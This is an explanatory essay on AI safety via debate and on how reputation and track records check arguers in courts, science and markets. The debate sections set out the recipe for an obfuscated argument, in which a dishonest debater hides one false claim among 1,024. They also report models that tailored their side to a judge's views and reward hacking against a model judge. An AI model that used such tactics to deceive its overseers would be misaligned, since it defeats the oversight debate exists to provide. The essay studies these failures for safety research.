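# Reputation and track records as checks on arguers, in human institutions and in AI debate

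## AI debate and arguments that neither side can refute

People who cannot follow an argument often judge the person making it instead, by how often that person has been wrong or has lied before. An arguer's track record is the list of their past claims, with what someone later established about each. Their reputation is what others believe about them because of that record. AI safety via debate, or debate for short, is a method of training AI systems that normally uses neither. Two AI systems argue, a judge picks a winner from the text of that one exchange, and the winner gets the reward. This can work as long as each side can point out the flaws in the other's case, but it becomes unreliable when an argument has a flaw that neither side can find.

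### How a debate runs

Developers shape much of what an AI system does through human feedback. A person rates the system's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works only if the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise systems on questions where no person can do this unaided, because the answer is too hard to follow or has a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system would look for the flaw and show it to the judge, and the first system could respond.

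In AI debate, two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge, either a person or a model that predicts people's verdicts, reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The reward depends only on that verdict and is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses. In some later versions, a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks it.

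A debater's policy is the way the model chooses its next statement, and it is determined by the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one complete debate, from question to verdict and reward. Over many episodes, training adjusts the weights so that the model makes more of the kinds of statements that win. Irving and colleagues proposed training through self-play, in which the same model plays both sides, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go. Self-play keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent could not refute. After training, the developers can stop running debates, ask the model a question and take its opening answer.

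The scheme assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can decide without hearing about every other consideration, such as the beaches. If each debater makes its best move at every turn, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they could have followed. Similarly, a novice can tell who won a game of Go between two masters by counting the score, without understanding the moves.

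Experiments give the bet some support. In the original paper's test, two programs argued over which digit a hidden picture showed, revealing six pixels between them to a weak judge. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% with random pixels. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain in judge accuracy with language models as debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared debate with training a single policy on a model judge's rewards in mathematics. The single policy's rewards kept climbing while its true accuracy peaked and then fell, and debate reduced this problem. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy, where one AI system argues unopposed, only when the judge was above a threshold of capability.

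The hope for debate also has a mathematical version, in which the judge is a fast computer program. This judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, if a single AI system gives it solutions to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe to be much larger and that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of 2^100 numbers,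 this takes about 100 rounds.

At every split, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. Under the theorem's assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, he always does.

### One false claim in 1,024

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems with people as debaters and judges. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them. The researchers changed the rules to block several dishonest tactics, but one still worked. One tactic they blocked was to make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. (With human debaters, a teammate stood in for the copy.)

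Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument for a false conclusion, built so that neither debater can locate its flaw even though both know the conclusion is false. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare such an argument to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and most likely the programmer can't either.

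Barnes and Christiano show how to build one in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks another statement, A, that has an even chance of being true as far as either debater can tell, and offers two claims in support:

- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

Claims (1) and (2) together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, (2) is false. If A is false, (1) is false and (2) is true, because in logic an implication with a false premise is true. The opponent knows that one of the two claims is false but can only guess at random which one.

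The debater then defends each half in turn, with two fresh even-chance statements B and C:

- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A
- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

The first pair together yields A, and the second pair yields "A implies F". The clumsy form has a purpose. If the debater had supported A with plain "B" and "B implies A", a false B would have added a false claim even in the case where A is true. "B implies A" is true whenever A is. So a true claim always splits into two true ones, a false claim splits into one true and one false, and the flaw never multiplies:

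| A | B | C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | (1.1) |
| false | false | either | (1.2) |
| true | either | true | (2.1) |
| true | either | false | (2.2) |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter.

The debater can keep splitting each claim in two. After k levels there are 2^k claims at the bottom, one of which is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. A judge who checks n of them at random finds it with probability n/2^k. At ten levels there are 1,024 claims, so twenty checks find the false one with probability 20/1,024, just under 2%. The judge would have to check 512 claims for an even chance. At twenty levels there are more than a million claims, and twenty checks find the false one about once in 52,000 tries.

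A recursive debate does worse than this judge because it follows one path down and ends at a single claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the opponent can only pick branches at random, it takes on average as many debates as there are claims at the bottom for the opponent to catch the flaw once. With ten levels, a dishonest debater would lose about one training episode in 1,024, which would give the models almost nothing to learn from.

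The same method works in ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, about 50% likely if its answer is wrong, and that an honest debater might also make. After doing this enough times, it has several unchallenged false premises, which it can use to support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could do this for every physics question they had studied.

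### The same transcript, honest or not

Suppose instead that the conclusion is true and that its proof also has 1,024 steps, all of which must hold. The dishonest debater objects that there is a mistake somewhere but says it can't tell where, and the honest debater replies that a mistake is very unlikely. With an obfuscated argument, the judge reads the same two speeches, but the honest debater makes the objection and the dishonest debater makes the reply.

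Spot checks barely help a judge tell an honest proof from an obfuscated one. Twenty checks will find no errors in the honest proof, but they will also find none in the obfuscated proof 98% of the time. A judge who initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should raise that only to 50.5% after twenty checks find no errors.

What the judge knows about the subject can sometimes help identify the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has publicly identified. The honest debater shows that the number is composite with a test that does not need the factors, and backs the test with a proof. The dishonest debater picks some X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can't say which of these claims is wrong without factoring the number. The dishonest debater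 can likewise say that the proof contains a mistake but that they can't tell which step is wrong. But the judge might learn that checking the proof is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is some evidence that it is sound, while failing to find the false claim about the factors is very little evidence that both claims are true. Barnes and Christiano accept that this example would probably not defeat debate.

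In the physics debates, the honest arguments were also long and fragile, so these features didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones. Each honest argument that Barnes and Christiano laid out already had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it. An expert's real reason for believing something may also be an intuition built up over many examples, which a lay judge can't check step by step.

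It is unclear how often trained debaters would reach arguments that neither side can refute. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the recipe may well not work for arbitrary claims, given how debaters' knowledge is connected, and that her honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving thought that the experiments since the original paper had been too weak to detect the problem.

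### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the objector becomes an estimator. A prover splits its claim into parts, the estimator assigns a probability to each part, and the prover earns reward by showing that one of those probabilities is wrong and in which direction. If neither can find the flaw in a false claim, the estimator slightly lowers its probability for every part, and the lying prover gains almost nothing. Honest provers can still win only under a stability assumption, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the verdict on the whole claim.

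The claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, and very unstable if 50 out of 99 do. Proofs in which every step must hold are also unstable. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a stronger protocol for the same stable problems and proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better while it treats human judgment as a black box that it can query but not look inside. By their measure, if the best argument for a claim needs both halves of every split, ten levels still require on the order of 1,024 queries. A judge who stays safe by rejecting obfuscated arguments therefore also rejects honest arguments with the same structure. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that she had always seen this as the difficulty, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring whatever might be obfuscated.

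Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models under the 2025 protocol on questions about long reading passages. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover hardly moved from its starting policy. Models of 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear learning either. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training finds, not scale. Their results don't seem enough to rule out scale, since all of these models are small by 2026 standards and they list model size among their own limitations. They write that the result does not refute the protocol, and they did not measure obfuscation.

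When a long argument depends on every step, the judge therefore sees a transcript that would read much the same whether or not the argument contained a mistake. People in that position consider who is arguing. A colleague who says there must be a mistake somewhere deserves a hearing if someone later found one most of the other times she said so. She deserves much less of a hearing if she says it about every argument, as a critic might if its training rewarded objecting, or if nobody, including her, knows how often a mistake was found. The judge in an AI debate normally has no such record to consult.

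## What an arguer's record says about a claim

Discounting a claim means giving it less credence because of the record of whoever makes it. People usually discount based on reputation, since few see the record behind it. Whether this is sensible depends partly on what the record measures.

### Being right, being sincere and winning

An arguer's claims can be true, the arguer can believe them, and a judge can accept them, but how often one of these happens is a poor guide to how often the others do. A sincere crank believes everything he says, though most of it is false. A barrister may win nine cases in ten without anyone learning how many of her clients told her the truth. Only a count of the arguer's true and false claims is a track record, because the other counts don't bear directly on whether the next claim is true.

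Researchers rate AI debaters by counting their wins. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a debater's win rate as the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer it defended. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters argue both sides of each question. Each question has one right answer and one wrong one, so every debater defends the right answer exactly half the time, whether it wins 80% of its debates or 20%.

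*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranks people and LLMs with a statistical model that estimates each debater's strength from who beat whom. A program decided some of the wins by checking formal properties of the dialogue, and readers decided others by picking the more persuasive speaker. Neither method checks whether the winner's claims were true.

Wins also don't show what a debater believes if the researchers choose its side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions told each debater to defend an assigned statement, never concede, and treat winning as its primary objective. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) let models choose their side, but told them about a judge whose views conflicted with their own prior beliefs. The models tended to choose the side that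 fit the judge's views. They were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, although their arguments against their own beliefs got higher quality ratings in head-to-head comparisons. So a win may be slight evidence that the debater believed its claim, but that falls short of evidence that the claim was true.

People also confuse a record of performing well with a record of giving good advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* describes four studies in which David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that top performers gave more advice than other performers but not better advice, at least in some domains.

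### How much a record should count

Bayes' rule combines a record with an argument. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule is:

*odds after hearing the argument = odds from the record × likelihood ratio of the argument*

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the judge would see this argument if the claim were true, divided by the probability if the claim were false. An argument that is four times as likely to appear when the claim is true multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. If the argument would look the same either way, the ratio is 1 and the judge can rely only on the arguer's record. An obfuscated argument has a ratio very close to 1.

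Suppose two engineers disagree about whether an old bridge can carry heavier lorries. Alice says it can and Bob says it can't, so exactly one of them is right. Other people have checked 40 of each engineer's earlier claims, and upheld 36 of Alice's and 24 of Bob's. Before seeing these numbers, the judge treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The judge then estimates the chance that an engineer's next claim is true as the number of upheld claims plus 1, divided by the number of checked claims plus 2. That gives 37/42 for Alice, or about 0.88, and 25/42 for Bob, or about 0.60.

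If the records are otherwise independent, the chance that Alice is right and Bob is wrong is 37/42 × 17/42, or 629/1,764. The chance of the reverse is 5/42 × 25/42, or 125/1,764. Because they disagree, they can't both be right or both be wrong. The odds that Alice is right are therefore 629 to 125, or about five to one, which is a probability of about 0.83.

Now suppose that Alice backs her claim with a calculation of 1,024 steps, and that twenty random spot checks find no mistake. So few checks would nearly always miss a single bad step, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.02, and the probability that her claim is true rises from 83.4% to 83.7%. Suppose instead that Bob produces a photograph of a crack in the main girder, and that such a photograph is 20 times as likely if the bridge is unsafe. The probability then falls to about 20%. Alice's good record raises the starting probability,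 but evidence that the judge can assess can quickly outweigh it.

The length of the records makes little difference here. If 9 out of 10 claims had been upheld for Alice and 6 out of 10 for Bob, the probability that she is right would be 0.78. The result also depends little on the assumption of independence. If the two engineers were never wrong about the same question, which is the least favourable case for Alice, she would still be right with a probability of 17/22, or 0.77. It matters much more whether the 40 checked claims resemble the present one. If Alice's were about garden sheds, 37/42 does not estimate her reliability about bridges.

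### Error and deceit

What the judge should infer from Alice's four false claims depends on how she came to make them. If they were honest mistakes, the judge should expect more mistakes at about that rate on similar questions, regardless of who gains from her answer. Her accuracy on other subjects is harder to predict. *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half jokingly, finding the economists who accepted an early date for the settlement of the Americas when that was unpopular, and investing in whatever company they recommend. If there is a general ability to pick out true claims from many competing ones, something like this should work.

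Someone who lies for gain will probably tell the truth when nothing is at stake, and may lie about any subject on which they know more than the listener. Suppose that Alice's four false claims were all lies, told on the only four occasions when someone was paying her to reach a particular answer. Her overall success rate of 90% then combines two very different records. On unpaid questions she has been right 36 times out of 36, and the same formula gives 37/38, or 0.97. On paid questions she has been right 0 times out of 4, which gives 1/6. If someone is paying her to call the bridge safe, the probability that she, rather than Bob, is right drops from 0.83 to 0.12.

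A judge may also be unable to tell from a clean record whether an adviser is honest or has just not yet had enough reason to lie. Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, model a decision maker who is unsure of both an adviser's ability and her integrity. If the adviser cares enough about seeming skilled and unbiased, that may deter her from misreporting, whatever her bias. The decision maker then gets good information but learns only about her ability, and would learn about her bias only if there were some misreporting.

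This matters for obfuscated arguments because a debater who builds one knows its conclusion is false. A record of honest mistakes doesn't help much in predicting whether a debater will build one.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice has no opinion in the field that they would trust. The experts' training makes them much better equipped than the novice to settle the question directly, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out. Goldman's novice assesses the experts instead. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

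A novice who can't check an argument may still notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman accepts this as some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A judge who sees only the transcript of an AI debate has little other evidence.

Counting the experts who agree with a claim can mislead when they copy one another. If a guru's follower believes whatever the guru believes, the follower will agree whether the guru is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio of that agreement is 1, so any number of such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion. A novice can often discover experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions,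 compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap doesn't show that anyone lied, since companies might mostly sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's claims without being experts themselves, because a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and easy to check at another. When Goldman wrote, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who repeatedly sees someone's predictions come true can infer that this person knows something, without learning what it is. Similarly, a car owner can see that a mechanic's repairs work without knowing why they do.

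Luck is a less likely explanation for a right answer when there are many possible wrong ones. A doctor who picks one medicine out of tens of thousands is unlikely to find the right one by guessing. Yes-or-no questions are a weaker test. Coin tosses would get at least 24 out of 40 right about 13% of the time, so Bob's record is hard to distinguish from guessing. Someone tossing a coin would do as well as Alice about once in 11 million attempts.

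Goldman does not think track records solve the novice's problem in general. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to look up the records of the expert witnesses. But experts with proven records can train other people and vouch for colleagues, so a novice who can check a few experts' records can have reason to trust many other people. His reply also depends on checkable claims, meaning claims whose truth someone will establish, now or later, without too much effort or expense, because a novice can't build a record from claims that nobody will ever check.

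Huang argues in *Track Records* that using records can backfire even when they are public and accurate. In Huang's simulation, scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and interprets the results with varying amounts of random error, and everyone can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. In one version, the scientists use these records only to rank each other. In another, they also shift their own beliefs towards those of the scientists with the best records. Learning from the top scientists made the group less accurate overall and made a scientist's standing a worse guide to the accuracy of their beliefs, because the group settled too early on the opinions of a few people. This is a serious problem for a community whose members learn from each other, but it seems less serious for an outside judge comparing two arguers who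 formed their views separately.

### The ad hominem objection

Many textbooks treat attacking the arguer instead of the argument as a fallacy, and discounting a claim because of the arguer's record can look like the same mistake. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought that whether a personal attack is fallacious depends on the case. His *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem* classes some personal attacks as fallacious, many as reasonable in context, and others as weak but not fallacious. In his view, their proper use is to criticise an argument by attacking the arguer's credibility. According to Scientific American, he considers such attacks usually fallacious but legitimate when the person's character bears on the point at issue.

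*Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* argues that ad hominem arguments are not a fallacy, because they are sometimes legitimate and a fallacy has to be a mistake every time. That settles whether to call them fallacies, but a judge still needs to know when they are legitimate. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, argues that people who judge arguments by the evidence alone are also committed to accepting some ad hominem arguments.

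In Bayes' rule, the arguer's record belongs in the starting odds and the argument belongs in the likelihood ratio. A judge who could check an argument makes a mistake by dismissing it because of the arguer's record. If a habitual liar announced the prime factors of RSA-2048, anyone with a computer could multiply them to check the answer, and the liar's record would no longer matter. But a judge who can't check a step has to take the arguer's word for it, so the arguer's honesty matters. A judge who has checked 20 of 1,024 steps is relying on the arguer's word for the other 1,004.

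Discounting is still unfair to an unreliable arguer who happens to be right. A judge who sided with Alice in every disagreement like the one about the bridge would be wrong about one time in six, and in those cases Bob would be right.

### How people gain and lose trust in advisers

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. This can affect advisers with good records as well as bad ones. Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute it to people knowing their own reasons for an opinion but not the adviser's. *Context of advice* counts these studies among those in which researchers can work out how much weight the advice deserved, and people gave it less.

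The participants also formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, which suggests that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. This may be rational. After 36 successes in 40, one more success would raise the estimate for Alice's next claim from 0.881 to 0.884, while one more failure would lower it to 0.860, a change more than seven times as large. For an arguer who is usually wrong, a success would move the estimate more than a failure.

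How sure the adviser sounded also matters. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested whether people consider a witness's calibration, which is how well the witness's confidence matches their accuracy. In the first of two experiments, as Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. A key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and in half the versions the witness gave the wrong time for a thief's departure from the victim's room. The students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when the witness made no mistake, but less credible when the witness got the time wrong. An uncertain prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a sure one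 who didn't.

In the second experiment, 103 people compared a confident and an uncertain witness who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, the participants found the confident witness more credible. After they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants found the uncertain one more credible.

The first experiment was small, with about a dozen students per version if the groups were equal in size. But in two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that calibration explained which of two opposing witnesses people believed, while neither confidence nor accuracy alone did. Judging people by their calibration seems to develop with age. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and children aged 5 and 6 all considered accuracy and confidence, but only the adults penalized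 informants for poor calibration.

The adults were right to do this. If an arguer says "60% sure" about 40 claims and is right about 24 of them, a judge can use the stated odds directly in Bayes' rule. If the same arguer had claimed to be certain about all 40, they would have misled anyone who hadn't seen the record.

People's trust also depends on things that aren't evidence of accuracy. *Trust is a two-way street* (2025), which draws on five studies with 1,599 participants, argues that people follow advice more readily when the adviser has shown trust in them. Language models can recognise a good record and still ignore it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found that several models could almost always identify which of two sources had the better record, but swapping the records changed their choices by anywhere from 0 to 100 percentage points.

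## How courts, science and markets use records of error and deceit

People who judge an adviser informally rely on memory and hearsay. Courts, scientific journals and online markets also keep written records, which strangers can consult before deciding whether to believe someone.

| Whose record | Who keeps it | What counts as an entry | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial witness | Criminal courts, and people who know the witness | A conviction, a past lie, a reputation for lying | Judge and jury |
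| Police officer | Police departments and prosecutors | A finding that the officer was dishonest | Defence lawyers, and sometimes jurors |
| Government lawyers | Judges, in their rulings | A false or careless statement to a court | Other judges |
| Scientist | Journals and retraction databases | A retracted paper | Other scientists |
| eBay seller | eBay | A buyer's rating | Later buyers |

Researchers can measure how much a recorded error or deceit harms a scientist or a seller by counting citations and sales. The evidence about courts is mostly what judges have done.

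### Witnesses and police officers

The Federal Rules of Evidence limit how lawyers in US federal courts may try to show that a witness tends to lie. Under Rule 608(a) (reproduced in the Eleventh Circuit's *Annotations and Comments*), a lawyer can call someone to describe the witness's reputation for truthfulness or give an opinion of the witness's honesty. The other side can offer evidence of a truthful character only after such an attack, so jurors don't usually hear that a witness has a good record for honesty.

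Under Rule 608(b), a lawyer can ask a witness about a particular past lie in cross-examination if the judge agrees that it bears on the witness's truthfulness. If the witness denies the lie, the lawyer generally has to accept the answer, because the rule bars outside evidence of specific conduct (OpenJurist, *28 USC Appendix Rule 608*). Without that bar, a robbery trial could turn into several smaller trials over matters such as what a witness once wrote on a job application.

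Criminal convictions are an exception, because another court has already established the facts. Rule 609 gives deceit more weight than other wrongdoing. The judge must admit a conviction for a crime that required a dishonest act or false statement, such as perjury or fraud. For other serious crimes, the judge weighs how much the conviction reveals about the witness's truthfulness against the risk that it will prejudice the jury. Lawyers usually can't use a conviction once ten years have passed since the conviction or the witness's release from prison, whichever is later. Honest mistakes don't count against a witness's character, though a lawyer can use them to question the witness's memory or competence.

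A defence lawyer can't ask about a lie that only the prosecution knows about. In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), a jury had convicted a man of passing forged money orders, largely on the word of a bank teller who had taken part in the scheme. The teller testified that nobody had promised to spare him from prosecution, but a government lawyer had made that promise. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The trial prosecutor hadn't known about the promise, but the Court held that a promise by one of the government's lawyers counts as a promise by the government.

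Prosecutors now apply the same duty to police officers. The prosecution must tell the defence if an officer who will testify has lied in a report or under oath and the lie could affect whether jurors believe the officer. Many prosecutors' offices keep lists of such officers, often called Giglio lists or Brady lists (the latter after *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 case on evidence that helps the defence). Practice varies on what puts an officer on a list and whether the officer can contest it. An officer who can't testify credibly is of much less use to a police department, so a single finding of dishonesty can end the officer's career.

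### When judges stop taking the government's word

Government lawyers in US courts start with more trust than ordinary litigants do. Under the presumption of regularity, a judge assumes that officials followed the rules and acted in good faith unless the other side produces evidence that they didn't. In Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for deference doctrine* (2025), a lawyer who spent 33 years at the Justice Department explains that this saves courts a lot of work. For example, if the government submits the file behind a decision and says it is complete, a court will investigate only if the challenger gives some reason to think that documents are missing.

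The presumption has limits. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that the Commerce Department had contrived its reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Justice Thomas objected that the majority had acknowledged the presumption without really applying it.

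Judges openly questioned the presumption much more often in 2025 and 2026 than before. The news organisation ProPublica reviewed hundreds of cases from President Trump's second term in which judges criticised Justice Department lawyers, and found more than 40 that explicitly mentioned the presumption. Just Security had identified 90 cases of judicial distrust by March 2026. Neither count gives a rate, because neither includes the number of cases in which judges accepted the government's word without comment. But ProPublica reports that the presumption was rarely discussed in court before this, and that the government almost always succeeded when it relied on it.

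One of the harshest rulings concerned the Justice Department's subpoena for the medical records of transgender minors treated at a Rhode Island hospital. On 13 May 2026, Judge Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee, threw out the subpoena and referred the department's lawyers to a review board for possible discipline. She found that the department had withheld information and misrepresented facts, including, according to ProPublica, whether the hospital had been in contact with the department. Raskin (2026), a letter from a Democratic congressman to the department's acting head, lists the case first among 15 in which judges found that the department had misled a court or defied an order.

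Other judges have changed what they require as proof. In New Jersey, Judge Christine O'Hearn wrote that she would no longer accept the government's statements of fact unless someone with personal knowledge made them under oath. Judges have lost trust because of carelessness as well as deceit. ProPublica describes a case in which the government attributed a 2009 marijuana conviction to a detainee who would have been 4 years old that year. In Washington state, Judge Lauren King set the presumption aside because the government's filings contained factual errors and conflicting statements. A judge deciding whether to detain someone needs accurate facts, so it may matter little whether the lawyer lied or failed to check.

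The Justice Department says its lawyers act with integrity and in good faith. Some of the criticism has also failed on appeal. After a federal grand jury refused to indict a defendant, prosecutors obtained the indictment from a local one. A magistrate judge in Washington, D.C. wrote in September 2025 that "the irregular is now the regular", but the chief judge overruled his order. Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge, told ProPublica that the dispute felt more like a political conflict than the normal work of the courts. However, Republican presidents appointed several of the critics, including McElroy.

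Every record attaches to a bearer, which may be a person, a name or an organisation. Here the bearer is mostly the department, so a government lawyer who has never misled anyone may lose a judge's trust because of what colleagues did in another state. In *194. Another Bad Week for the Presumption of Regularity*, the law professor Steve Vladeck recalls warning early in the administration that a department without credibility would struggle with simple litigation. He had also expected courts to find it harder to defer to officials, even when deference was warranted. When that happens, the department has to prove true statements that judges would once have accepted.

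### What a retraction costs a scientist

Journals retract papers from the scientific literature because of fraud, plagiarism or mistakes. Retractions are rare, at roughly one for every 10,000 articles by an estimate from the 2010s. They are easy to look up in the Retraction Watch database, which held 26,504 retracted papers by May 2021. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) matches retractions to the profiles of the most cited scientists. It reports that 2.8% of US scientists with top-ranked careers had a retraction, compared with 8.2% of their Chinese counterparts.

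To measure how a retraction affects trust in a scientist, researchers look at citations of the scientist's earlier papers, whose quality the retraction does not change. Citations of the retracted paper reveal little about that trust, since scientists have an obvious reason to stop citing it. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) compared 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted with 759 authors whose articles appeared next to the retracted ones in the same journal issues. It excluded earlier papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one, because a retraction can turn readers away from a whole line of research. Citations of the remaining papers fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group, and the loss seemed permanent.

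*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) covered a wider range of disciplines and found that, after a retraction, citations to each of an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year, even for papers up to a decade old. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves. This makes sense if readers care about honesty as well as accuracy, because authors who report their own errors show that they will admit a mistake at some risk to themselves.

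Azoulay and colleagues found that citations of a scientist's earlier work fell by an average of 17.6% after a retraction for misconduct, and by 8.2% even after one for an honest mistake, such as a contaminated sample. Readers who rely on a result need its author to have been both careful and honest, so either kind of retraction gives them a reason to doubt the author's other work.

### Eminent and junior authors

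Among the medical faculty, eminent scientists lost more than their less distinguished peers after misconduct, but not after honest mistakes. Azoulay and colleagues explain this with a version of Bayes' rule. Suppose that scientists are either reliable or unreliable, and that retractions are α times as frequent among the unreliable ones. A retraction then divides the odds that its author is reliable by α:

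*odds after the retraction = odds before the retraction ÷ α*

Readers might consider an eminent scientist 90% likely to be reliable and a less established one 50% likely. If α is 2, as it might be for a mistake, the eminent scientist falls to 82% and the other to 33%. The eminent scientist loses less because readers attribute the retraction mostly to bad luck. If α is 25, as it might be for fraud, the eminent scientist falls to 26% and the other to 4%. The eminent scientist then loses 64 percentage points and the other only 46, because the other had less trust to lose.

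The data fit this pattern loosely. Eminent scientists fairly clearly lost more for misconduct than for mistakes, but it is less clear that they lost more than every other group. The explanation also has a problem. If misconduct were a much stronger sign of unreliability than a mistake, and eminent scientists were more reliable, misconduct should account for a smaller share of their retractions than of other scientists', but the share was about the same. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that other scientists may overestimate what misconduct reveals, or may hear more about fraud when a famous person commits it. Scientists may also withhold citations as a punishment, which would discourage fraud but make the loss a poor measure of how far readers had revised their beliefs.

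Junior scientists do worse when they share a retracted paper with a senior one. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2013) compared co-authors on the same paper and found that eminent ones lost few citations after misconduct. Azoulay and colleagues report that the junior authors in that research often suffered severely. The two studies' results are compatible because Jin and colleagues compare people within a team, while Azoulay and colleagues compare mostly senior people across teams. Retraction notices seldom help readers decide whom to blame. Only 24 of the 376 medical faculty had clearly been singled out as responsible, so readers often have to guess and may blame the junior author.

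Scientists who did nothing wrong can also lose citations when a past collaborator commits misconduct. Hussinger and Pellens found that such collaborators lost 8–9% of their citations relative to a control group, according to *Exploring Structural Dynamics in Retracted and Non-Retracted Author's Collaboration Networks* (2024).

### Careers after a retraction

Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, matched 2,743 authors who had a retraction with similar authors who didn't, and found that those with a retraction stopped publishing earlier. Among authors in the larger sample whose careers had ended, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. That figure leaves out authors who were still publishing in 2020, so the share among all authors with a retraction is lower. Authors were much more likely to leave if they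 had at most three years of experience, or if the retraction was for misconduct or plagiarism rather than a mistake.

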